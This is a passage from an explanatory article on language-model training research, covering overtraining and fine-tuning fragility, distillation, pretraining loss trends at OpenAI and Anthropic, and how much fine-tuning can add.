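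The bottleneck is therefore unlikely to make today's 1B to 10B models stall on benchmarks. The main uncertainty is vocabulary size, because these experiments used vocabularies of roughly 30,000 to 50,000 tokens and K2-Horizon's has 250,624. Even below 1 billion parameters, a collapse late in training doesn't seem inevitable. Alibaba trained Qwen3 0.6B on 120 times as many tokens as Pythia, and the base model scored 52.8% on MMLU.

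### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

Developers often train small models for much longer to make up for their size. Hoffmann and colleagues' advice comes to about 20 training tokens per parameter, but K2-Horizon's 7B model trained on about 3,100 per parameter. The extra pretraining improves the base model, but some of the improvement can disappear during fine-tuning.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned successive checkpoints (versions saved during pretraining) of OLMo-1B, a model released by the Allen Institute for AI. They chose the best learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for each checkpoint. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After fine-tuning on a dataset of assistant conversations, however, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored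 up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token one on an instruction-following test, and about 2% lower on general benchmarks such as ARC. That checkpoint did no better than one with half as much pretraining.

The explanation is that fine-tuning moves a model's parameters away from the values that pretraining found. For small movements, the pretraining loss rises by roughly

½ × *c* × *r*²

where *r* is the distance moved and *c* is the curvature, or how steeply the loss climbs in that direction. If longer pretraining doubles the curvature, the same fine-tuning does twice as much damage to what the model had learned. Taking smaller steps reduces *r*, but the model may then learn less of the new task.

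To test this, Springer and colleagues pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to their parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. At first the gains from extra pretraining outweighed the added damage, but beyond some point the damage grew faster, and models were worse after the noise was added than those trained for less time. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern.

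The effect was not observed in OLMo-7B, which also trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, while the effect in the 1B model began at about 2,500. If the token threshold grows in proportion to model size, the 7B model would reach it at about 17 trillion tokens. K2-Horizon's 7B model trained on more than that, but nobody has established that the threshold grows in proportion to size.

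#### The role of the learning rate

Later work attributes much of the problem to how developers end pretraining. They usually lower the learning rate towards the end, which improves the base model's loss. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found that this also leaves the model in a region of the loss surface with higher curvature. They studied SmolLM3 3B and Apertus 8B, whose developers had kept the rate constant for most of pretraining. In both models, sensitivity to noise stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose sharply once it began to fall. In SmolLM3, forgetting during fine-tuning jumped at the same point. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

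Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters with several schedules, including one that never lowered the learning rate, and searched for the best fine-tuning rate for each. Before fine-tuning, the constant-rate models scored 1.7 points (1B) and 0.8 points (8B) below the best alternative. After fine-tuning, they scored 0.3 and 1.1 points above it. The 0.3-point lead is small enough to be noise, but the reversal appeared again when the researchers added a mid-training stage, with leads of 0.8 and 1.1 points.

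The learning rate may not fully explain why longer pretraining makes models more fragile. In the small models that Springer and colleagues pretrained themselves, the rate fell to zero in every run, and the longer runs still produced more fragile models. But the longer runs also spent more steps at low rates, so the effects of training length and learning rate are hard to separate.

Developers can also reduce the curvature directly. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), who include several of the researchers behind the original finding, used a method called sharpness-aware minimisation in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. At each step, the training program first shifts the parameters a short way in the direction that increases the loss, then calculates its correction from there. This favours parameter values that tolerate small changes. With this method, fine-tuning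 a 60-million-parameter model on code, after training on 192 billion tokens, raised the pretraining loss by 0.1 instead of 0.5.

Each training step takes about twice as much computation as usual, but the method also works when developers use it only near the end of training. Watts and colleagues used it to train OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, on another 50 billion. The model then lost 31% less of its general ability after fine-tuning on mathematics than it did with the standard recipe. It also lost 40% less when they rounded its parameters to 4 bits, as people often do to run a model on their own computers.

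Overtraining is therefore more a problem with particular training recipes than a fixed limit on small models. But because of it, the base model that scores higher on a benchmark won't always make the better finished model.

### What small models learn from larger ones

Distillation can improve a small model's reasoning without adding much knowledge, and the storage measurements suggest why. Many problems share the same steps, such as setting up an equation, splitting a task into cases or checking a result. These steps appear thousands of times in the teacher model's solutions, and the student model can reuse them on new problems. An obscure fact may appear there only once or twice. It also helps answer few other questions and uses additional storage capacity.

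Mistral's distilled base models, from 3B to 14B parameters, fit this account because they beat their 24B teacher on MATH but not on MMLU. The comparison is imperfect because the models' training data may also have been weighted towards mathematics.

Training a model to reason at length doesn't add missing facts either. Li compared 30 pairs of models or settings with and without extended reasoning, and reasoning raised factual recall by only 2.3 points on average. Most of the benefit was on moderately obscure questions, where the answer may be stored in the model but hard to retrieve. Reasoning didn't improve recall of the most obscure facts.

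A small model can also practise reasoning through reinforcement learning, without a teacher. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares this with distillation, using models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One was trained on long written solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, and another was trained with reinforcement learning. The paper counts how many problems each model could solve at least once in repeated attempts. It concludes that distillation gave the small model new ways of reasoning, while reinforcement learning did not take it beyond what the base model could already do.

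A developer who already has access to a strong teacher will therefore probably find distillation the better way to improve a small model.

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found that models with 3 billion parameters or fewer did not consistently improve when trained on long solutions or on the output of larger models. They did better when trained on a mix of long and short solutions, or on a mix of solutions from larger and smaller models, probably because a small model can copy the style of a long solution without being able to carry out every step.

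Three billion parameters is not a firm boundary, as the MATH score of Mistral's 3B model shows. The distillation method may matter too. Very small models may learn more easily when the teacher corrects text they generated themselves, as in the K2 Team's 0.9B model.

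## Whether pretraining gains from larger models are shrinking

A small model can store only a limited number of facts. Developers of large models face other limits, mainly the supply of good text and the cost of running the model after training. If they only add parameters, the loss formula predicts a smaller gain each time. In practice they also change the data and training methods, so pretraining can keep improving even as each added parameter helps less.

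### Enough text for the parameters

Hoffmann and colleagues' advice amounts to about 20 training tokens per parameter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, has almost exactly that ratio. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need 56 trillion tokens to match it, more than the 45 trillion that DeepSeek used for V4.1-Flash.

But the advice comes from dense models, and K3 uses only 104 billion parameters per token. If only those parameters count, about 2 trillion tokens would be enough. The Qwen team estimates that a sparse model matches a dense one with five times its active parameters, which would put the figure in between, at about 10 trillion. Several open developers already train on more than that, so today's sparse models are probably not short of text the way Gopher was.

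Good text may still be scarce. A developer who filters web pages strictly has fewer left and has to show the model the same ones dozens of times. Patel and Han (2026) point out in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that this works worse than training on a larger collection of lower average quality. They suspect that large models have enough capacity to take in mediocre text without losing the useful parts.

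Many developers also train on text that other models wrote, as the K2 Team did with about 10 trillion tokens. Patel and Han didn't test how far such text can replace new human writing. They think the main source of pretraining progress would stall if the benefits of such text were limited, but they have no particular reason to think this will happen.

### The cost of serving

A developer pretrains a model once, but a larger model takes more computation every time someone uses it. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, about a third of what training on a token takes. Once users have generated three times as many tokens as the model was trained on, serving has used about as much computation as pretraining.

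Training a smaller model for longer can therefore take less computation overall, once the model's use is counted. With Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants, a dense model with 35 billion parameters needs about 3.6 trillion tokens to match the loss of a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion. Pretraining then takes 30% more computation, but each answer takes half as much. Halving the size again is a worse trade-off, because the model would need about 29 trillion tokens and five times the pretraining computation of the 70-billion-parameter model. A model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could not match that loss with any amount of text.

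Memory is a separate limit. At 4 bits per parameter, K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, but a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has only 1.1 terabytes of memory. Ivanov had to leave even the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Pro out of a study of open models, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, because it didn't fit on the machine. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov argues that a company can serve a larger closed flagship model to all its users only if it has enough of the right hardware, such as Google's Ironwood chips. Nvidia has a rival system coming, the Rubin Ultra NVL576, but Nesov expects that customers won't finish installing most of these systems until 2029.

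### Why leading models shrank after GPT-4

OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters, GPT-3 had 175 billion two years later, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, had an estimated 1.8 trillion. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) calculated that the largest models would have had nearly 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024 if that trend had continued. Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

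OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish parameter counts, so Erdil inferred them from speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at 55 tokens a second at most and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil used a model of serving costs to estimate that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, but warned that the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. His figure for Anthropic's Sonnet is closer to a guess. The best two open models at the time, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.3, had published sizes of 123 and 70 billion parameters, and both outscored the original GPT-4.

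Erdil attributes much of the reversal to demand. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, so many people used these models that serving them became a large part of total costs, and developers trained smaller models on more text. Meta kept its model at 70 billion parameters from Llama 2 to Llama 3 but used over seven times as much training text. Developers also distilled large models into smaller ones. Reasoning models added to the pressure to keep models small, because a model that writes ten tokens of reasoning for every token the user sees has to be fast and cheap to run. Developers also found that they could use computation to generate better training text instead of training a larger model.

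Part of the change came from developers replacing a scaling rule that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020. For ten times as much training compute, that rule called for 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as many tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues' rule calls for about 3.2 times as many of each. The switch made models smaller, but it was a one-time correction.

None of these reasons rules out that a larger model would have scored better. Erdil expected model sizes to grow again, with an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4. Erdil also guessed that models with 1 to 10 trillion parameters, given more time to reason, would be preferred to 100-trillion-parameter models, which would cost nearly as much as hiring a person.

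### Larger open models, but sparser ones

Open developers have since passed GPT-4's estimated size with mixture-of-experts models. The last column below gives the standard estimate of training compute, based on active parameters and training tokens.

| Open model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405B | 405B | 15.6T | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
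| DeepSeek V3 | 2024 | 671B | 37B | 14.8T | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1T | 32B | 15.5T | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6T | 49B | 33T | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8T | 104B | Not published | Unknown |

From Llama 3.1 405B to Kimi K3, total parameters grew sevenfold while active parameters fell by three-quarters. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about a quarter of the computation that Meta used for its 405B model. K3 would have taken about half as much as the 405B model if it trained on as many tokens as V4-Pro. Open developers have added parameters in a way that mainly increases memory use, so total parameter counts have grown much more than training computation.

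### The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

By early 2025, some observers thought pretraining had reached its limit. Caputo (2025) wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* of growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall". Outsiders could not check this directly for the leading closed models because their developers kept pretraining losses secret.

That changed on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki describes progress in predicting text as the key to understanding advances in AI. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, whose rule developers had followed before 2022, responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He gives Anthropic's loss curve and calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting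 how strong a model will be after pretraining. The values below are the two companies' figures as reported in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) and *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026).

| Developer | Model | Date | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
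| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| OpenAI | Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 |
| Anthropic | Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | Early 2024 | 0.295 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 |
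| Anthropic | Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 means it gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, as a geometric mean. GPT-6.2 Astra gave it about 47%. Small differences in loss can matter a great deal. OpenAI says that groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model whose loss was about 0.76.

The two companies' loss figures are not comparable. Claude 1 has a far lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, even though Astra is much stronger and was released more than three years later. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own private code, and that one codebase may be much more repetitive than the other. Different tokenizers also change the loss. If a model's total loss on a file is 100, its loss per token is 1.0 when the tokenizer splits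 the file into 100 tokens and 0.8 when it splits the file into 125. The lowest possible loss on each codebase is also unknown, so a fall of 0.01 may be easy to achieve on one and hard on the other. The remaining evidence is the shape of each company's curve over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. People who thought in 2024 that pretraining had stalled were therefore roughly right about the models OpenAI was releasing, although GPT-4.5 was an exception.

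Anthropic's rate of improvement changed much less. Its loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 0.024 a year from there to Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. The decline in 2026 looks steep only when unreleased models are included. The rate between Mythos Preview and the unreleased November model was about 0.043 a year, but this probably exaggerates the speed because it compares a model that had reached release with one that hadn't.

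### The break in February 2026

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They plotted loss against release date and, leaving out the unreleased model, fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. METR's range for the speed-up is about 4 to 10 times, according to 机器之心.

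The ratio depends on which models OpenAI chose to release. GPT-4.5, which was larger than the models released around the same time, had a loss of 0.876 in February 2025, while o3, released two months later, had a loss of 0.902. From GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.067 a year, which is three times the early rate instead of seven times. Part of the break may therefore come from OpenAI returning to larger base models once it could afford to serve them. The second line also covers only nine months.

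gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a page on the forum LessWrong, attributes the break to a backlog. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of accumulated research, with plenty of spare computing power to use. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman described a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, in similar terms. gw estimates that five to six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, enough for another large training run. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly what happened, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat.

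If gw is right, the steep slope is a one-off, and an average over a longer period is better for predicting future progress. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by about 0.04 a year, which is nearly twice METR's early rate and a quarter of METR's later rate.

A rival explanation is that AI systems now speed up research on pretraining. Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who observed that much past progress on training data looks like work automated researchers could do by training models on different text and comparing the results. If this explanation is right, the steep rate could last. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI considers another wave of fundamental pretraining advances conceivable as soon as 2027. Both explanations imply a steep fall in 2026, so the published curve isn't yet enough to distinguish them.

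METR found no acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to match the one in loss. The index, from Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI's highest listed score rose from 147.1 for o3 in April 2025 to 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December, or about 12 points a year. It then rose to 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, or about 15 points a year, but the error margins are too wide to show that the rate changed over so short a time. Anthropic's internal version of the index, which covers a longer period, puts o3 at 149 and GPT-6.2 Astra at 176.4, a rise of about 17 points a year.

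The index had started rising faster earlier, while OpenAI's loss was flat. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, around the rise of reasoning models. In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist traces that acceleration to OpenAI and finds a similar doubling of speed at Anthropic only in late 2025. Models with equal loss can differ widely in ability after post-training, so loss and the index need not move together. A fall of 0.01 in loss also need not add the same number of ECI points at every level.

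### Whether testing on code distorts the curve

The philosopher Toby Ord objects that OpenAI measures loss on code, which developers now emphasize more in training. Loss would then fall faster on this test than on ordinary text, and some of the apparent acceleration would come from the greater focus on code. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve's shape is an artefact but accepts that it could be, and notes that OpenAI admits having little held-out data.

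Ivanov's evidence against the objection comes from 19 open reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of their base models on code, web text and other material, all newer than the models' training data, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. The three losses correlated strongly. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because larger models predict every kind of text better, so the losses could correlate strongly even if newer models had improved more on code than on other text.

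Another of Ivanov's results bears more directly on Ord's point. Ivanov predicted each model's ECI score from its loss and release date, and the estimated effect of the date was about the same whichever kind of text the loss was measured on. If newer models had improved especially on code, the estimate based on code should have differed from the others. But OpenAI's training data may have shifted further towards code than that of open models, so only OpenAI can settle the question, by publishing its models' losses on other text.

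A change of tokenizer could also distort the curve. OpenAI switched to a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published curve doesn't correct for it. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 3% fewer tokens, the loss per token would rise by about 0.027 with no change in the model's ability. That would be enough to hide more than a year's progress at the early rate. The flat stretch would then be partly due to the tokenizer, but the fall after GPT-5.2 would not be, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

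### Better data and better methods

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes OpenAI's curve as confirmation of the title's claim but would like to see the losses plotted against training FLOPs. A curve over time mixes the effects of larger models, more computation, better data and better methods. OpenAI's curve is therefore good evidence that pretraining is still improving, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how much adding parameters helps.

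Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs each to train, and in many cases far less, 机器之心 reports. That limit is 2.6 times the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B two years earlier. Kaplan's explanation is that most of the growth in capability has come from better algorithms, although developers still need vast amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The disclosure doesn't include parameter counts, and a sparse model can be very large without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOPs. A model with 104 billion active parameters, as K3 has, would need to train on 160 trillion tokens to reach that figure.

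It is easier to estimate how quickly training becomes more efficient than to determine why. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates for language models, all of which put the gain at roughly threefold or fourfold each year. Epoch AI, the source of one estimate, finds that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months.

Patel and Han tried to divide such gains between data and models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public text dataset and one openly published training recipe, including its architecture, optimiser and learning-rate schedule. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The oldest dataset is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on far more of the web and uses a trained classifier to select text that improves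 models.

They then trained small models, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs each, on combinations of recipes and texts from different years. Because the training text varied, they compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests instead of by loss.

At the largest budget, better data improved scores as much as using 12.0 times the computation, and better recipes as much as using 3.7 times. The two effects were largely independent. A simple sum of them explained 88% of the variation in scores, so a newer recipe helped about as much with old text as with new. If the gains multiply, they amount to a 44-fold improvement over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year, well below the other estimates.

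Scale probably explains some of that shortfall. The K2-Horizon flagship used about 200,000 times as much computation as the largest models in the experiment. Patel and Han argue that new architectures and optimisers were valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible, by keeping them stable and within memory limits, and a small experiment can't detect this benefit. They also expect careful selection of text to matter less for large models, which have capacity to spare. Both points suggest that the experiment overstates how much data matters at the frontier.

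With such a small budget, the comparison also doesn't test the effect of a larger supply of text. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOPs is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on fewer than 6 billion tokens. If Patel and Han used a similar ratio, there was enough text even from 2019 that no model had to repeat any, and the 12-fold gain came from quality alone.

Some of that quality may come from text that gives models practice for the test. Newer web text can contain more questions and answers, and a filter that picks text for its effect on model performance may keep more of them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this kind of practice accounted for nearly all of the newer base models' lead at equal compute on MMLU and GSM8K. Giving every model in Patel and Han's grid the same practice questions before testing would show how much of the 12-fold gain remains.

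## What fine-tuning on examples can and cannot add

Few open developers can afford to pretrain a large model, so in early 2023 many instead fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on answers collected from ChatGPT. The developers of one such model, Vicuna, claimed it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* and concluded that open developers would gain more by building better base models.

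### Imitating ChatGPT

Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned the base models GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on 0.3 to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the fine-tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

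Scores on MMLU, HumanEval (a programming test) and Natural Questions (a test of factual knowledge) stayed flat or fell as the researchers fine-tuned on more imitation data, but rose steadily with the size of the base model.

The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the LLaMA base model also wrote a list 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens of imitation data, it did so 81% of the time, about as often as ChatGPT did on a second try (83%). Raters who lacked the time or expertise to check the facts could easily mistake a confident, well-organised answer for a correct one.

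Narrower training worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions and fine-tuned LLaMA on those alone. ChatGPT scored 31% on the test.

| Natural Questions score (%) | Base model | After broad imitation | After targeted imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Fine-tuning on 6,000 targeted examples raised the 7B model's score on this test above that of the 13B base model, which is nearly twice as large. It is unclear how much of the gain was new knowledge, because an answer counts only if it matches the reference exactly. Training can therefore change the score without changing what the model knows, raising it if the example answers are short and lowering it if they are long and conversational.

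The experiment supports the limited conclusion that a small, broad collection of a stronger model's answers won't give a weak base model the stronger model's abilities. The advice to build better base models goes beyond this evidence, because Gudibande and colleagues used size as a stand-in for base model quality and didn't compare a larger base model with the fine-tuning data the same money would buy. They thought broad imitation might work with a far more varied dataset, closer in size to a pretraining corpus.

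### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In the same month, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a general reason why fine-tuning might add so little. Its superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a few good examples should be enough to teach the format.

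"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens in all, with varied requests and a uniform style of response. On 300 test prompts, human raters judged the resulting model's responses at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning on human feedback, in 65%. Raters also tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

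Two smaller experiments suggest the same thing. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B model on up to 16 times as many examples from one source, but the quality of its responses did not improve. They also added 30 conversations to LIMA's 1,000 single exchanges, and the share of excellent replies in longer chats rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty examples seem far too few to teach a model to hold a conversation, so most of that ability must have come from pretraining.

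All of this evidence comes from judgements of response quality, the kind of measure that made the ChatGPT imitations look good. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, showed that such judgements can be very misleading for mathematics. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 problems from GSM8K's training set. The LIMA-trained model scored 14.7% on GSM8K, and the other scored 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, judging with the LIMA study's instructions, preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers on 84% of the problems and the other model's on 0.24%.

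### Reasoning scores that keep rising

Raghavendra and colleagues also fine-tuned models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on increasing numbers of examples, up to 10,000. Scores on mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps roughly followed a power law:

score ∝ *D*^(1/*b*)

*D* is the number of examples and *b* is a constant fitted to each model and task. If *b* were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.6. This law cannot hold indefinitely, because the score would pass 100%, but scores did not plateau early within the range tested.

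GPT-4o sorted the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting errors had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, while reasoning errors kept falling as the dataset grew. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can do more with a larger dataset than with a handful of examples. It doesn't prove that the model acquired new reasoning abilities, and Raghavendra and colleagues allow that the model may have learned to apply abilities it already had.

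Pretraining also mattered a lot in their results. Better base models stayed ahead at every amount of fine-tuning data, and larger models gained more from additional examples. But that ordering does not always hold. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave older and newer base models of equal compute the same practice, the older ones caught up.

### How much information an adaptation takes

Part of the dispute is about what "superficial" means. Some researchers have called an adaptation superficial because it takes few examples, others because it changes few parameters, and others because a good prompt achieves the same thing with no training. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put all three on one scale, the length in bits of the shortest program that gets a given model to a given score. The program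 may contain a prompt, training examples or new parameter values, in compressed form.

The first gains take only a very small program. With a minimal prompt, the OLMo 3 32B base model scored below 30% on GSM8K, and a program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised its score to 72.2%. Reaching 78.4% took a program of about 150 kilobytes, and much larger programs added little more. These results fit both sides of the earlier argument, since a few hundred bytes can bring out most of what the model can do on this test, but the remaining points take far larger programs.

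The number of bits needed also depends on the model. The base version of SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, needed about 50 billion bits to reach its best GSM8K score, 58.4%. That is about 16 bits per parameter, enough to replace the entire model. The developer's post-trained version reached 82.8%, and almost any short program was enough to get close to that score. The developer's post-training data included GSM8K's training problems, which partly explains the difference. Still, the researchers' best score for the base model was clearly not its ceiling.

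These lengths are upper limits, because nobody can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist. Measuring how much shorter the program becomes when it can use the model would show how much pretraining contributed. But that requires the shortest program that solves the task without a model, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues have no practical way to find it.

### Elicitation and teaching

Fine-tuning elicits an ability if the base model already has it but doesn't show it, and teaches the ability if the base model lacks it. Both can produce the same rise in score. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, try to distinguish them by how much a model has to absorb from its training examples:

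excess description length = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* × *L*

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss, in bits, on the *i*th answer just before it trains on that answer, and *L* is the finished model's average loss on unseen questions. The sum is large if the loss stays high during training. Subtracting *n* × *L* removes the part of the loss that training doesn't remove.

Suppose two models each train on 1,000 answers, and both start with a loss of 3 bits per answer and finish at 1 bit. The first stays at 3 bits for 100 answers and then drops to 1, so its total is 1,200 bits, an excess of 200 over the 1,000 bits it would have totaled at its final loss. The second model's loss falls steadily throughout, so its total is about 2,000 bits and its excess about 1,000. Their final scores could be the same, but the second model took in five times as much information, which suggests that it had more to learn.

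Donoway and colleagues expect the excess per example to fall from the start in elicitation. In teaching, it should rise at first, because a model may need to learn several parts of a skill before any of them helps with new questions. They report this difference in experiments on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. In the most informative test, they first taught a model multiplication in another notation. Learning the target task then took 10 to 100 times less information, and the excess per example followed the elicitation pattern instead of the teaching pattern. *Bits That Count* applies the measure to science questions, reading comprehension and other tasks, and finds that a single example can sometimes elicit much of a model's best performance.

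The measure can count learning a format as gaining ability. A model that has to learn to begin with "The answer is" absorbs some information unrelated to the problem, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. The result also depends on the training algorithm, and the theory doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half the gain from full fine-tuning, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovers 95%. So few parameters can hardly store a new skill, which suggests that ordinary fine-tuning on these tasks mostly elicits abilities the model already has. But these percentages are relative to the gain from full fine-tuning on the same task, and a much larger or better dataset might have taught the model more.

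Larger models may also have more latent ability to elicit. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, 29 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 substantially improved the reasoning of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, while the 1.5B and 7B versions gained little or got worse. These models had already been post-trained, so some of their latent ability may have come from Alibaba's fine-tuning rather than pretraining. Small models can still learn to reason from a teacher, since distillation on far larger sets of solutions has worked.

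### Why new facts are hard to add

Models in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments had to be trained on each fact about 1,000 times to store as much as their size allowed, whereas a fine-tuning dataset may contain a fact only once.

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can also make it worse at recalling facts it already knew. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted factual questions by whether Google's PaLM 2-S base model knew the answers. They asked each question with ten different prompts, and for each prompt took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. If none of the 170 answers was right, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

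The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. As it learned them, it began to hallucinate, giving false answers to questions it could previously answer. The table compares the checkpoint that did best on a separate set of questions, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, with the model after 50 passes, when it had memorised every example.

| Facts used for fine-tuning | All test questions, best checkpoint | All test questions, 50 passes | Well-known facts, best checkpoint | Well-known facts, 50 passes |
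|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answered correctly before | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes answered correctly before | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

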